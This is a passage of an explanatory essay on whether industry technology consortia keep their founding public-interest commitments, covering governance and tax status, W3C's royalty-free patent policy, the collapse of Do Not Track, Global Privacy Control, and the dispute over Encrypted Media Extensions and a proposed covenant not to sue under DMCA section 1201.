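# Do industry technology consortia keep their founding public-interest commitments over time?

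## What technology consortia are and what they promise

A technology consortium is an organization that companies form and mostly fund to write shared standards or maintain shared technology. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the specifications behind web pages. The FIDO Alliance writes those behind passkeys, which let people log in without a password, and the OpenID Foundation maintains a standard for using one account on many sites. The Linux Foundation hosts the core of the Linux operating system and hundreds of other software projects, and in late 2025 it set up the Agentic AI Foundation for software that AI agents share. Google led the Open Handset Alliance, which launched the Android phone system in 2007.

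Most of these consortia began by promising that anyone could use the technology, that no single company would control it, and sometimes that the public would benefit. A consortium's founding commitment is whatever it promised in its first charter, bylaws or launch statement, not what outsiders hoped it would do.

### Why rivals cooperate

Competing companies still need some things in common. A phone that works on only one network is worth less to its owner and so to its maker. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, trace large-scale industrial standards to two pressures in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Big buyers such as the US military, Ford and AT&T wanted interchangeable parts because these made purchasing cheaper, and engineers wanted their work to be compatible across borders. Companies share software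 for similar reasons. If ten firms need the same underlying software and none of them makes its money from it, they can split the cost of one good version.

The harder problem is getting rivals to trust the technology's owner. Suppose a lock maker publishes a free protocol for electronic door locks and invites its rivals to build on it. After one rival has spent three years doing so, the lock maker starts charging for the protocol or changes it so that the rival's locks stop working. Economists use the term hold-up for the danger that whoever controls a technology will change the terms after others have invested in it. Sensible rivals foresee this and don't use the protocol. The owner can persuade them to adopt it by handing it to a shared body and promising neutrality.

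A founding commitment therefore has a commercial purpose, which affects how long it is likely to last. The owner has good reason to keep the promise while it still needs others to join, but less reason once they have built their products around the technology and can't easily leave.

### Consortia and their neighbours

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the best-known formal standards body. Its members are national standards bodies, and a company normally takes part through its own country's body. In the United States, the benchmark for a formal process is Circular A-119 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2020). It directs federal agencies to use standards from bodies with five attributes rather than write their own. The process must be open to interested parties, balanced so that no single interest dominates, and based on consensus, with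 due process and an appeals procedure.

Most consortia deliberately fall short of that list. Andrew Updegrove, a Boston lawyer who had represented more than 100 standards groups, most of them consortia, went through it item by item for the government in *Response of Andrew Updegrove to Request for Comments* (2014), while the circular was being revised. Virtually all consortia, he wrote, charge a membership fee before anyone may help write a standard. He believed that few had a formal appeals process, since appeals take weeks or months. In a traditional body, members submit objections in writing, and the committee must answer each one in writing before the standard can pass. Consortium members mostly argue things out on a call, and anyone who misses it has to rely on the minutes. In return, the public gets standards faster and almost always for free, whereas many formal bodies fund themselves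 partly by selling theirs.

Updegrove, who was defending his clients' way of working, thought that non-technical representatives in consortium working groups "would have little point". This is his weakest argument. It may hold for the shape of a plug, but it is much less true of a specification that determines how much information about its user a browser gives advertisers. Two standards practitioners quoted by Baron and colleagues said more bluntly that consortia must be small groups with similar preferences to be effective, and that almost by definition they must be exclusive.

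An open-source foundation is a nonprofit that holds the name, infrastructure and rules of software that anyone may use and change. In *Open Source Is Not One Thing*, Ouf and Hussein (2026) distinguish software under such a foundation from company-backed software, where one firm controls the direction and earns revenue from the product, and from code that competing firms build together. They concede that these types overlap. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, is both under a foundation and built by competing firms. The Linux Foundation is an open-source foundation that also counts as a consortium because companies pay for it.

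Foundations supply servers, mentoring, legal help and rules. To see how much the rules matter day to day, *Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023) compared the Apache Software Foundation's written policies with what developers discussed on public mailing lists. It covered 208 projects in Apache's incubator, the programme that new projects must pass through. On topics with many rules, developers' messages echoed the wording of the policies. But those topics did not take up more of the projects' attention, and neither attention to them nor echoing the rules had much to do with whether a project graduated. The result is a good reason not to judge a foundation by how many rules it has, although Apache is only one foundation and mailing lists show what developers discuss better than they show who holds power.

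A campaign group has no specification or code to maintain. Donors fund it, and it can oppose a standard outright without losing access to a market. Inside a consortium, it is outnumbered by vendors and usually has no product that the other members depend on.

### Seats, votes, patents and names

Most consortia sell membership in tiers, and a company's tier determines how many seats and votes it gets. In a hypothetical Latch Alliance that maintains a door-lock protocol, five founding companies each pay $300,000 a year and appoint one director. Sixty smaller companies each pay $10,000 a year and together elect two directors, or one for every thirty companies. The five founders therefore supply about 71% of the dues and hold about 71% of the board seats.

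The board controls the budget, the staff and the rules of admission. A separate technical committee, whose members may win their places on merit, usually decides what goes into the specification or the code. Engineers may therefore judge every proposal fairly while the board decides which proposals get staff, so a consortium can be neutral in its technical decisions but not in its staffing.

OMB defines consensus as general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity, with a fair hearing for objections. In practice, much depends on who declares that agreement exists. If the chair does, and no one above the chair can hear an appeal, a determined minority can lose without a vote.

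Many standards bodies make participants agree in advance to license any patents that a standard requires, either free of charge (royalty-free) or for a reasonable fee. Without that promise, a company could help write a standard, wait for everyone to adopt it and then demand payment for an invention the standard requires. OMB expects the promise to bind anyone who later buys the patent as well. The choice between the two kinds of license matters most to people who give software away, because they have no revenue per copy to cover even a small fee. Neither kind of promise covers patents whose owners never took part.

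A foundation can also hold the trademark on a project's name. An open-source licence lets anyone copy the code and start a fork, a separate version developed without the original project's agreement, but it doesn't let them use the trademark. A company that keeps the trademark on software it wrote can therefore decide what others may call their versions. If a foundation holds the trademark instead, the company can't take the name with it when it leaves the project.

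### Public charity or trade association

In the US, technology consortia mainly fall under two sections of the tax code, 501(c)(3) for public charities and 501(c)(6) for trade associations, which the law calls business leagues.

To qualify as a charity, an organisation must serve "a public rather than a private interest", according to the governing regulation, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019). In one of its examples, an art museum with an independent board sells the work of unknown local artists and passes 90% of the price to them. The museum fails the test, even though promoting art is an acceptable purpose, because its main activity benefits the artists financially. By the same reasoning, a charity that maintained software chiefly for the benefit of three sponsors' products would risk failing too. If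 a charity closes, its assets must go to another exempt purpose or to government, and its articles may not give them to members. Donors can usually deduct their gifts. In exchange, the IRS bars charities from election campaigns and limits their lobbying, which is why some campaign groups choose a different status.

A trade association owes its duty to an industry. Under the IRS's *Exemption requirements*, it must work to improve conditions in one or more lines of business and draw meaningful support from its members. It may not pay out its earnings to private individuals. Particular services for individual members don't count towards its purpose; the IRS's *Improvement of business conditions* gives advertising that carries members' names as an example. An applicant must show that its work will advance a trade "or the interests of the community", so the tax code allows a trade association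 to serve the public but doesn't require it to. The eCFR's *Business leagues, chambers of commerce, real estate boards, and boards of trade*, the one-paragraph regulation for these bodies, has no counterpart to the charity rule on leftover assets.

Charity status is thus the stronger public commitment on paper, but users can do very little to enforce it. The tax authority can withdraw the exemption, and state attorneys general can usually pursue the misuse of charitable assets, but a person who merely relies on the technology generally has no standing to make a charity keep to its mission.

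### Capture, drift and defection

Promises fail in different ways, and the differences matter for deciding what might have prevented the failure.

Capture happens when one group of members gains enough control of seats, money or staff to turn decisions in its favour and against those the body said it would serve. In the Latch Alliance, the two biggest lock makers might enrol four subsidiaries as top-tier members, giving them six of the eleven board seats, and vote down a cheap design that the small makers want. In a cruder real case, the National Fire Protection Association, an American body with about 30,000 members and a formal process, was due to vote in 1980 on allowing plastic tubing for electrical wires. Membership was open and a simple majority decided the vote, which made capture easy. According to the court's account, reproduced by Baron and colleagues, steel producers recruited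 230 people to join and vote against the plastic, including a sales director's wife, and paid over $100,000 in fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The plastic maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the steel producers.

A body drifts when its goals, rules or activity move away from its founding commitment, whether or not anyone has captured it. After ten years the Latch Alliance might spend most of its budget on an annual conference and a certification badge, while its test of whether one company's key opens another's lock is years out of date. Formal bodies drift too. In 1994 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission called on national standards bodies to provide "balanced representation" of groups such as producers and consumers. Their 2019 revision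 asks only for an opportunity for an appropriate balance. Baron and colleagues attribute the change to trade rules and practical experience, and ISO's guidance still warns against dominance by any one group.

Defection means that a member leaves, ignores what the members agreed, or takes the work to another forum. For example, the Latch Alliance's largest member could pay its dues, send engineers to every meeting and still ship locks that open only to its own keys. Consortia themselves owe much to defection. In the late 1980s, large information technology companies turned away from the broad, consensus-based standards bodies and began working with one another instead. Leaving sometimes leads to a better body, so defection alone is poor evidence of bad behaviour.

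### Three older theories

Sociologists worried about such failures long before software existed. Michels, in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, asked why socialist parties that preached equality ended up under the control of a few officials. Thousands of members can't meet to settle every dispute, so they choose delegates. At first they control the delegates closely; one Italian farm workers' league made its negotiators carry a written authority signed by every member. As the work becomes more complicated, it requires experts, who become full-time officials, and members learn what is going on from summaries. "Who says organization, says oligarchy," Michels concluded. He also described how leaders can use committee seats to keep control. When German socialist leaders failed to suppress a youth movement, they set up a committee to guide it, with four seats for the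 party executive, four for the trade unions and four for the young people, who were outnumbered two to one.

Michels's theory needs adjusting to fit a consortium. The members he described were workers with little time or money, whereas a consortium's largest members are companies with lawyers and can easily monitor the staff. His mechanism therefore applies more to the sixty small members than to the five large ones. A consortium that sells its board seats is also an oligarchy from the start, so it has no democratic period to decline from.

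Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in the American South. The agency brought powerful local farm interests into its decisions to secure their support. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation absorbs outsiders into its leadership to head off a threat. The agency gained the support it sought, but the farm interests shifted its agricultural policy towards better-off farmers. Selznick distinguished this sharing of real power from a more formal kind of co-optation, in which outsiders receive a place and a share of the responsibility but little say. A consortium that offers a seat to a civil-society critic may be offering either kind.

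Robert Merton's essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940) describes officials who come to treat a rule as the goal it was meant to serve. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The authorities refused Balchen American citizenship because the American expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States. A standards committee can similarly follow its process exactly, answer each comment, and still publish a standard that fails the people it was for.

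### How to tell whether a body kept its word

Whether a consortium has kept its commitments depends first on the exact wording of its founding text. A promise that it "will license free of charge" is firmer than a statement that it "aims to encourage openness", but critics often judge a consortium that stated only the aim as though it had made the promise.

Consortium promises vary in how enforceable they are. A company can rely on a patent licence in court, but a sentence in a launch announcement usually gives nobody an enforceable right. Tax status, antitrust law and bylaws, which members can vote to amend, fall between the two. In the United States, a 2004 statute gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits, but only if their procedures include openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. Contreras (2019) describes a case in which AMTSO, a consortium concerned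 with testing anti-malware products, claimed that protection. The Justice Department argued that the court should not dismiss the claims against AMTSO, because whether it met the statute's definition was a question of fact.

The best evidence comes from times when keeping the promise cost members money. A promise kept before then proves little. If every member of the Latch Alliance wanted the protocol to be free anyway, keeping it free for ten years shows only that their interests had not changed. The last thing to consider is whether the consortium keeps its commitment now, since consortia sometimes break a commitment and later repair it, or honour it for fifteen years and then stop.

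A consortium can have a good record on all four counts and still produce a bad outcome for the public. In their founding texts, many consortia promise interoperability, meaning that different companies' products work together, or neutrality between members, and never mention the public interest. The Latch Alliance could keep its protocol free, treat all sixty-five members fairly and approve, by honest consensus, a feature that sends landlords a record of each time a tenant comes home. The Alliance would have broken no promise to the tenants, because it made them none, but they would still have a serious complaint about the locks.

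## The W3C's founding promises and the failure of Do Not Track

Tim Berners-Lee, who had invented the web at CERN, founded the World Wide Web Consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in October 1994. Companies investing in the web had urged him to do it. According to MIT News' *LCS announces Web industry consortium*, computer makers, software firms and network providers wanted "a vendor-neutral convenor". Berners-Lee said the consortium would bring the web's many strands into one consistent architecture, so that rapid progress would not bring "creeping incompatibilities". Members would receive the consortium's sample software before its public release.

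These founding commitments were fairly modest. They covered neutrality between companies and compatibility between products, and MIT's announcement contained nothing about patents or web users' privacy. The consortium's language later grew warmer. W3C's *Happy 25th anniversary, World Wide Web Consortium!* (2019) described its work as keeping the web "open, accessible, and interoperable for everyone around the globe".

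W3C members pay an annual fee that depends on their size. In 2014, American members paid from $2,250 for the smallest firms to more than $68,000 for large companies, according to Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*. A higher fee buys no extra votes, unlike a higher tier in the Latch Alliance. Each member names one representative to an Advisory Committee, which reviews proposed standards and new projects.

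Working groups write the standards. Member companies send their employees, and the chairs can also admit outsiders free of charge as "invited experts". The chairs decide when a group has reached consensus, which under W3C's definition does not require unanimity, and groups use majority votes only as a last resort. A finished standard is called a Recommendation. For most of W3C's history, Berners-Lee, as Director, had final authority to approve or refuse a standard and to open or close a working group.

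### The patent promise

CERN put the basic web software into the public domain in 1993, and for most of the 1990s web developers could ignore patents. W3C had no firm rule on them. In August 2001, *W3C Patent Policy Framework* (Herman, Peterson and colleagues, 2001) proposed one, under which each working group would choose in its charter between royalty-free licensing and "reasonable, non-discriminatory" fees. Four of the six authors worked for Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Philips and Apple. Herman and colleagues argued that the web was converging with telecoms, broadcasting and consumer electronics, where companies routinely charge for patents in standards.

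The draft would have tightened the rules in one respect by requiring every member to license its essential patents on at least reasonable terms unless it opted out patent by patent. Public comment focused on the fees. Message numbers in W3C's own digest of the comments, *Public Issues for Patent Policy Framework of 20010816* (2001), run past 750 for September and 1,500 for October. Some were form letters, and some came from people who thought W3C would charge them to use the web. The strongest complaint was that any fee, however reasonable, would shut out developers who give their software away. Others wrote that W3C was becoming a pawn of big business. A few supported the fees.

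According to a timeline that Dubost posted to a W3C mailing list, W3C's first reply, on 2 October, kept the fee-bearing option and drew even more protest. Eleven days later, W3C announced its next steps, and Eben Moglen and Bruce Perens, two well-known advocates of free and open-source software, joined the patent group as invited experts. The next draft, in February 2002, required royalty-free licensing from everyone in a working group.

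Berners-Lee approved the final policy in May 2003. He wrote in the decision that more members had backed it than had backed any recent technical standard, but acknowledged that some still opposed it (reprinted in Cover Pages 2003). People usually cite the version dated 5 February 2004, which changed only some links and one administrative detail (W3C 2004).

W3C's patent policy requires anyone who joins a working group to license, free and worldwide, any patent needed to implement the standard. The obligation lasts for the life of the patent, even if the participant later leaves W3C. A participant can exclude a particular patent only by naming it before a deadline, normally 150 days after the first public draft. W3C will not approve a standard if it knows of an essential patent that is not available free. An exception requires consensus from a special advisory group, followed by public comment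 and a review by the members. The policy does not bind companies that never join the working group.

Twenty-two years later, the wording of the promise is almost unchanged. Under the current text, which W3C (2025) dates to 15 May 2025, the consortium still refuses to approve standards that need paid licences, with the same narrow exception. The main change favours implementers. Licences now take effect from certain late drafts, whereas the 2004 policy covered only the finished standard, so developers no longer have to wait for final approval. After W3C became an independent nonprofit in 2023, its staff and chief executive took over the Director's part in the process. W3C still uses that process. In September 2025 it set up an advisory group over patents that might affect a protocol for showing web content on a second screen. CADE's *W3C clears path for continued work on Open Screen Application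 Protocol* reports that the group recommended continuing the work.

W3C kept its promise of a web free of patent fees, which cost some members the chance of royalties but probably cost others little. Berners-Lee argued on commercial grounds that such a web would grow faster and that companies would earn more from what they sold on top of it. W3C could also enforce the promise, since it decides who may join a working group and which documents it will publish. It had no such power over the companies whose cooperation it needed for its next big public-interest project, Do Not Track.

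### A line in every web request

A web page usually loads material, such as an advert or an invisible image, from companies the reader has never heard of. Each company's server receives a request from the reader's browser and can record which page the request came from. By storing a small file called a cookie in the browser, an advertising network can recognise that browser on thousands of unrelated sites and build a profile of its owner's interests.

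In 2007 a coalition of American advocacy groups, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for a public list of tracking companies that browsers could block, modelled on the register of people who refuse telemarketing calls. The proposal failed. *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (Hoyt, 2020) traces the simpler version that replaced it to July 2009, when the researcher Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm wrote an add-on for the Firefox browser. It added two lines to every request, one refusing targeted advertising and the other refusing tracking. Soghoian wanted both because many advertisers' opt-outs stopped the targeted adverts but not the data collection. Developers later dropped the first line and settled on one, "DNT: 1". That made the signal easier to explain but obscured the distinction between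 targeting and tracking, which W3C's members would spend years arguing over.

A server that receives the Do Not Track signal can stop tracking or carry on as before, because the signal itself blocks nothing. Adding it to a browser took minutes. Firefox did so in January 2011, soon after FTC staff endorsed the idea in December 2010. Internet Explorer and Safari followed that spring, and Chrome in November 2012. The signal also needed a standard for how websites should respond to it. Microsoft submitted a proposal to W3C, and about a hundred people attended a workshop at Princeton in April 2011, which led W3C to form the Tracking Protection Working Group.

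The group first met in September 2011, with a charter that ran to July 2012. It had to write two documents, one defining the signal and the other, on compliance, setting out what a site had to do to honour it. Under the charter, the work would count as a success only if browsers adopted the result and industry complied.

### What counts as tracking

At Princeton the participants had tried to choose a definition of tracking by humming, a custom borrowed from internet engineers in which the louder hum wins. They split fairly evenly. One participant complained to Tene and Hughes, "There are billions of dollars at stake", and said the future of the internet depended on who hummed louder.

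The central dispute was over data collection. Advertising companies offered to stop showing targeted adverts to people who switched the signal on, but wanted to keep collecting data about them. Privacy advocates thought those people were refusing the collection itself. Consumer Watchdog's *Tim Berners-Lee To Decide Fate Of W3C Privacy Group* described the two sides as still deadlocked after two years.

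A second argument was over how thoroughly a company had to disguise the data it kept. Shane Wiley of Yahoo thought it was enough to hash each user's identifier, which means using a formula to turn it into a meaningless string. But the same identifier always produces the same string, so a company can still link all of one person's visits together. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, and Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, argued that data was still personal if someone could re-identify it. The dispute was partly about facts, as Tene and Hughes treat it, but whether a pseudonym is good enough also depends on what the user is supposed to be protected from, and the group had never settled that.

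Advertising companies also disagreed among themselves. Rules that bound mainly "third parties", such as advertising networks whose code runs on other companies' sites, would favour "first parties", the companies whose sites people visit deliberately. Alan Chapell, a consultant to advertising firms, worried that the 2013 draft served companies such as Google, Apple and Yahoo at the expense of smaller networks, according to AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocates Reach For Cyanide Pill On ‘Do Not Track’ Process*.

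### Microsoft changes the default

In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn on the Do Not Track signal by default. The group had assumed that users would turn it on themselves, which advertisers could accept because most people never change their settings. Since a widely used browser would now opt people out automatically, advertisers retreated from the compromises under discussion.

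Roy Fielding, a scientist at Adobe and an editor of the specification, changed the code of Apache, a widely used web server, so that it would discard the Do Not Track signal from Internet Explorer 10. His reasoning was fair, since the signal was supposed to express the user's choice and a default setting expresses the manufacturer's. But a site that may decide which browsers' signals reflect a real choice has an easy excuse for ignoring any of them. Microsoft stopped turning the signal on by default in April 2015.

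All six people whom Tene and Hughes interviewed called Microsoft's decision a cataclysm for the group. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two of them had run separate privacy negotiations for the US Commerce Department and the California attorney general. One participant said that trust had gone after Microsoft acted alone to gain an edge over Google. Mayer, by contrast, recalled that the prospect of a collapse led privacy advocates to make concessions, and that advertisers later hinted at concessions when browser makers threatened to block cookies.

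### The break in 2013

In June 2013 Mayer counted 10 in-person meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails so far. The deadline for a near-final draft had slipped from January 2012 to July 2013. He proposed that the group disband if it missed the July deadline.

In July the chairs, Matthias Schunter of Intel and Peter Swire, a law professor, rejected a compliance document proposed by the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an umbrella body for American advertising associations, and kept the group's existing draft. Computerworld reported that the DAA's proposal would have let advertisers continue to profile people who had asked not to be tracked and show them adverts based on their visits to other sites. The chairs ruled that the proposal was at odds with the group's mission and would confuse consumers.

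This decision is some evidence against the view that paying members simply control W3C, because the advertising industry lost despite having far more people in the group than the advocates did. Industry's numbers may have been more useful for delay. Mayer thought the advertisers had packed the group to make any agreement they disliked very hard to reach, and the record fits that explanation at least as well as it fits the idea of simple control.

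Mayer resigned at the end of July, and Swire left in August to join a presidential review of surveillance. On 17 September the DAA withdrew. Its managing director, Lou Mastria, wrote to W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, that after two years the group had still not defined tracking or the harm it was meant to prevent. He accused Swire of discarding W3C's established procedure and said the DAA would convene its own forum. The letter is printed in full in AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits ‘Do Not Track’ Group*. Three of the DAA's member associations, including the Interactive Advertising Bureau, stayed in the group.

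By then, W3C had asked the participants whether to continue. Schunter (2013) set out five options, from continuing with the chairs' plan to a vote of no confidence, and noted that Berners-Lee would make the final decision. When the results came in on 9 October, only 43 people had answered, and Pfeifle counted 66 who had not.

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with the chairs' plan | 16 | 26 |
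| Finish the signal first, then compliance | 21 | 15 |
| No confidence, stop work | 20 | 22 |

The DAA and several of its fiercest critics voted to stop. The DAA could still vote because it had been a participant in August. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy called the proceeding "a farce", and John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog wrote that there was nothing dishonourable in admitting defeat. Jaffe voted to continue, saying he knew of no other venue where a standard might emerge. The chairs continued the work, finishing the signal first and postponing the hardest questions.

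### Closure

By January 2017, both of the group's documents had reached Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C looks for working implementations. But that month the group gave up on the harder half of the job. Its new charter, W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter*, states that the group "does not plan to prescribe a specific approach/policy" for how sites should respect a user's preference. The group now mainly hoped that the signal might help sites obtain the consent that European privacy law requires.

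On 17 January 2019, W3C closed its Do Not Track working group. Jia (2019) wrote on W3C's behalf that the specification would become a Note, which lacks the standing of a standard, because "adoption has not proceeded". The published reasons were a lack of deployment and no sign of planned support from browsers, third parties or the wider industry.

Members had argued over that wording a few months earlier. Jason Novak of Apple wanted it to record that sites had failed to respond to the signal in any meaningful way. Fielding (2018) accepted the change but objected that "more than enough sites" had implemented the specification for it to advance, which "was never a high bar". Both could be right, because a site could implement the protocol by reporting how it treated the signal, without agreeing to track anyone less.

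Twitter stopped honouring the signal in May 2017 because no industry standard had emerged. Apple removed it from Safari in March 2019, saying that trackers could use it to help tell browsers apart. Hoyt adds that so few browsers sent the signal that those that did stood out. By then browser makers were turning to technical measures that didn't need advertisers' cooperation, such as blocking third-party cookies.

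### Three explanations

The failure has three common explanations: the advertisers defected, W3C ran the process badly, or the signal had no law behind it.

The advertisers defected in the sense used here, since the DAA left after losing a decision and took the work to its own forum. Most sites and networks ignored the signal throughout. But Mayer had resigned before the DAA left, and in October advocates as well as advertisers voted to stop. The advertisers also did not break an agreement, because the group never reached one. Their conduct looks more like a refusal to make a costly promise, which any company in their position could have been expected to consider.

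Tene and Hughes put much of the blame on the process. Nobody knew whose agreement counted as consensus, and Mayer said the rules depended on whom you asked and when. The chairs had little authority to close an argument, so old questions kept returning, and by March 2014 the group's tracker listed 242 issues. Advocates were unpaid volunteers arguing against paid lobbyists. Nick Doty, who worked on privacy at W3C, and Deirdre Mulligan, a law scholar at Berkeley, observed in a 2013 article that lawyers and government-relations staff had steadily replaced the engineers. Some participants thought this made agreement harder, because engineers treat a disagreement as a problem to solve. Tene and Hughes rely on a handful of interviews and often quote Mayer, who had quit in frustration, but the poll comments and the DAA's letter contain much the same complaints about procedure.

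A better-run group might have finished its compliance document by 2013, but it is hard to see why advertisers would have followed it. They did not follow the one the group eventually produced. An earlier W3C privacy standard, P3P, also failed, even though its specification was finished. The 2002 standard let sites publish their privacy policies in a form browsers could read. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of sites posted bogus policies to get past its cookie controls.

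The lack of a law therefore best explains why Do Not Track failed. Tene and Hughes note that participants could stall without penalty, because no regulation would have followed if the talks collapsed. Websites could also receive a Do Not Track signal without accepting any terms. The W3C's patent policy, by contrast, required a company to accept its terms before helping write a standard, and a court could hold the company to them.

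### A similar signal with law behind it

Global Privacy Control is close to a test of this explanation. A group of privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers launched it in October 2020. Technically it is almost the same as Do Not Track, a single line, "Sec-GPC: 1", that a browser adds to its requests. Unlike Do Not Track, it invokes rights that already existed in law, chiefly the right under the California Consumer Privacy Act to tell a business not to sell or share one's personal data. California requires businesses covered by the act to treat the signal as a valid request. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case brought by the state's attorney general, who alleged, among other things, that it had ignored the signal.

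By 2026 about a dozen states required businesses to honour signals of this kind. Colorado's rules also address the question Microsoft raised in 2012, whether a default setting counts as the user's choice. A setting that is already on in a preinstalled browser does not count, but a person's decision to install a browser marketed for its privacy can. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo's browser support the signal, and a California law signed in October 2025 will require browser makers to offer such a setting from 1 January 2027. W3C's Privacy Working Group has taken on the specification, and this time it only has to define the signal, because legislators have decided what a site must do.

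Global Privacy Control is also a narrower request than Do Not Track was, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of legal backing. In most states it covers the sale of data and targeted advertising, but a site may still record what its own visitors do. Do Not Track's advocates wanted to stop outside companies from collecting browsing histories at all. A narrower request might have won more support in 2012 even without a statute. In states with no such law, sites can still ignore Global Privacy Control as freely as they ignored Do Not Track.

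## The W3C and copy protection in browsers

From 2013 to 2017, alongside the Do Not Track dispute, W3C members argued over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a technology that lets browsers play copy-protected films. Advertisers never accepted the terms W3C wanted for Do Not Track, but companies had already agreed on EME among themselves and wanted W3C to publish it. A minority of members, led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wanted W3C to approve EME only if members promised not to sue people who broke the protection for lawful reasons.

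### How a browser plays a locked film

Film studios rely on digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts what viewers can do with a film on their computers. For years browsers could play such films only through plugins, separate programs such as Adobe Flash and Microsoft Silverlight. In February 2012 several members proposed that W3C replace the plugins with a standard interface, according to Mercier's *Information about W3C and Encrypted Media Extensions (EME)* (2016).

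When a subscriber opens a film, the video arrives encrypted, and the page asks the browser for a decryption module that can handle it. The module creates a request for a key, which the page forwards to a licence server. The server checks that the subscriber may watch and sends back a licence. The page passes the licence to the module, which decrypts the film.

W3C standardised only this exchange of messages. The module is a closed product that its maker licenses to browsers, and Google, Microsoft and Apple make the main ones. W3C therefore maintained that EME was not DRM. Halpin (2017), in *The Crisis of Standardizing DRM*, found it unclear what other purpose EME could serve. He had resigned from W3C's staff over the dispute, so he was hardly neutral, but Netflix described the technology in much the same way. In a statement that W3C (2017) published, Netflix welcomed the standard and praised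 the "integration of DRM into web browsers". EME also requires browsers to support Clear Key, a simple scheme that needs no closed module but leaves the key unprotected in the browser, so it is of little use to studios.

### Section 1201

In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1201 of the act bans breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and distributing tools for doing so. A person can break this law without copying anything illegally, for example by decrypting a Blu-ray disc to watch it on an unauthorised player, as the US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) explains.

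Congress included exemptions for researchers in section 1201, but they are narrow. Someone studying encryption must first have made a good-faith effort to get permission, and a security tester needs authorisation from the computer's owner or operator (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*). The Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions every three years and has included some security research since 2015, but these exemptions cover only the act of breaking a lock, not distributing tools. EFF sued in 2016 to have the law struck down on free-speech grounds. It lost on appeal in August 2024, when the court held that the law regulates conduct rather than speech, according to the law firm Finnegan.

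Section 1201 matters more for a browser than for a DVD player because the decryption module is closed code on the computers of people who visit hostile websites every day. A researcher who finds a security flaw in it may risk a lawsuit by publishing the details. The evidence that this deters researchers comes mostly from people asking for exemptions. For example, EFF quoted Jay Radcliffe, a security consultant with diabetes, who had followed his lawyer's advice not to test insulin pumps and injected himself by hand because he didn't trust the pumps. As of 2017, Halpin knew of no section 1201 case that had involved EME.

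The law could also affect people with disabilities. Software could scan a streaming service's whole catalogue for strobe effects and warn viewers with photosensitive epilepsy, while no group of volunteers could check that many films by eye. But EFF (2017) pointed out that the software would have to bypass the copy protection to do this.

### The proposed promise not to sue

In May 2013 EFF announced that it had become a full W3C member to challenge DRM from inside. That September, Berners-Lee ruled that protected video was within the scope of the group working on HTML, the language of web pages, and overrode EFF's formal objection. W3C later moved EME to a working group of its own.

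In late 2015, EFF offered to stop opposing the standard if W3C adopted a "nonaggression covenant". Participants in any W3C group writing a DRM specification would promise never to sue anyone under section 1201, or similar laws abroad, for breaking an implementation of the standard, publishing one that didn't comply with it, or disclosing a flaw. Members could still sue for copyright infringement.

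EFF modelled the covenant on W3C's patent policy, under which companies already gave up a legal right as a condition of joining a working group. Some members objected that film companies, the most likely plaintiffs, generally didn't belong to W3C. EFF answered that the patent policy doesn't bind the most litigious patent owners either and is still worth having. It added that DRM makers, several of which were W3C members, can establish their right to sue more easily than film studios can.

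EFF usually described the covenant as protection for people who bypassed DRM lawfully, but the published text set no condition on the purpose of the bypass. A studio could still have sued a pirate for copying, but it would have lost its most direct claim against whoever wrote the pirate's software. Companies that sold DRM to studios had an obvious reason to refuse the covenant.

### The covenant's defeat

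W3C considered the idea at length. In November 2015 its Technical Architecture Group, a mostly elected body that looks after the web's overall design, stated that W3C policy should keep broad testing of web technology possible. A task force then spent several months on the covenant, and members exchanged hundreds of emails. According to W3C, a large majority of members would not accept EFF's text or another member's variant of it.

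EFF claimed that W3C never put the question to its members. Halpin also wrote that the covenant never went to a formal vote, although W3C's account refers to a version that members "voted on". There may have been an informal poll, but members' discussions were confidential, so outsiders can't settle the point. According to Cory Doctorow (2016), the writer who represented EFF, Berners-Lee could have required a covenant before renewing the working group's charter or made one a condition of final approval, but did neither.

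By early 2017 about 23 members had opposed extending the charter, according to Le Hégaret (2017), W3C's project lead. That spring, dozens of members voted against publishing EME without safeguards, including the German National Library, Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People and the browser maker Brave.

In June, Joseph Lorenzo Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had led the early campaign for Do Not Track, proposed a much narrower covenant. His proposal, which opened the mailing-list thread *A potential compromise on EME?* (2017), covered only researchers looking for privacy and security flaws. According to EFF, Netflix's representative dismissed it out of hand. This refusal reflects worse on the companies than their refusal of EFF's version. The narrow covenant would have left them free to pursue people who sold tools to pirates, so the breadth of EFF's text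 can't have been their only objection.

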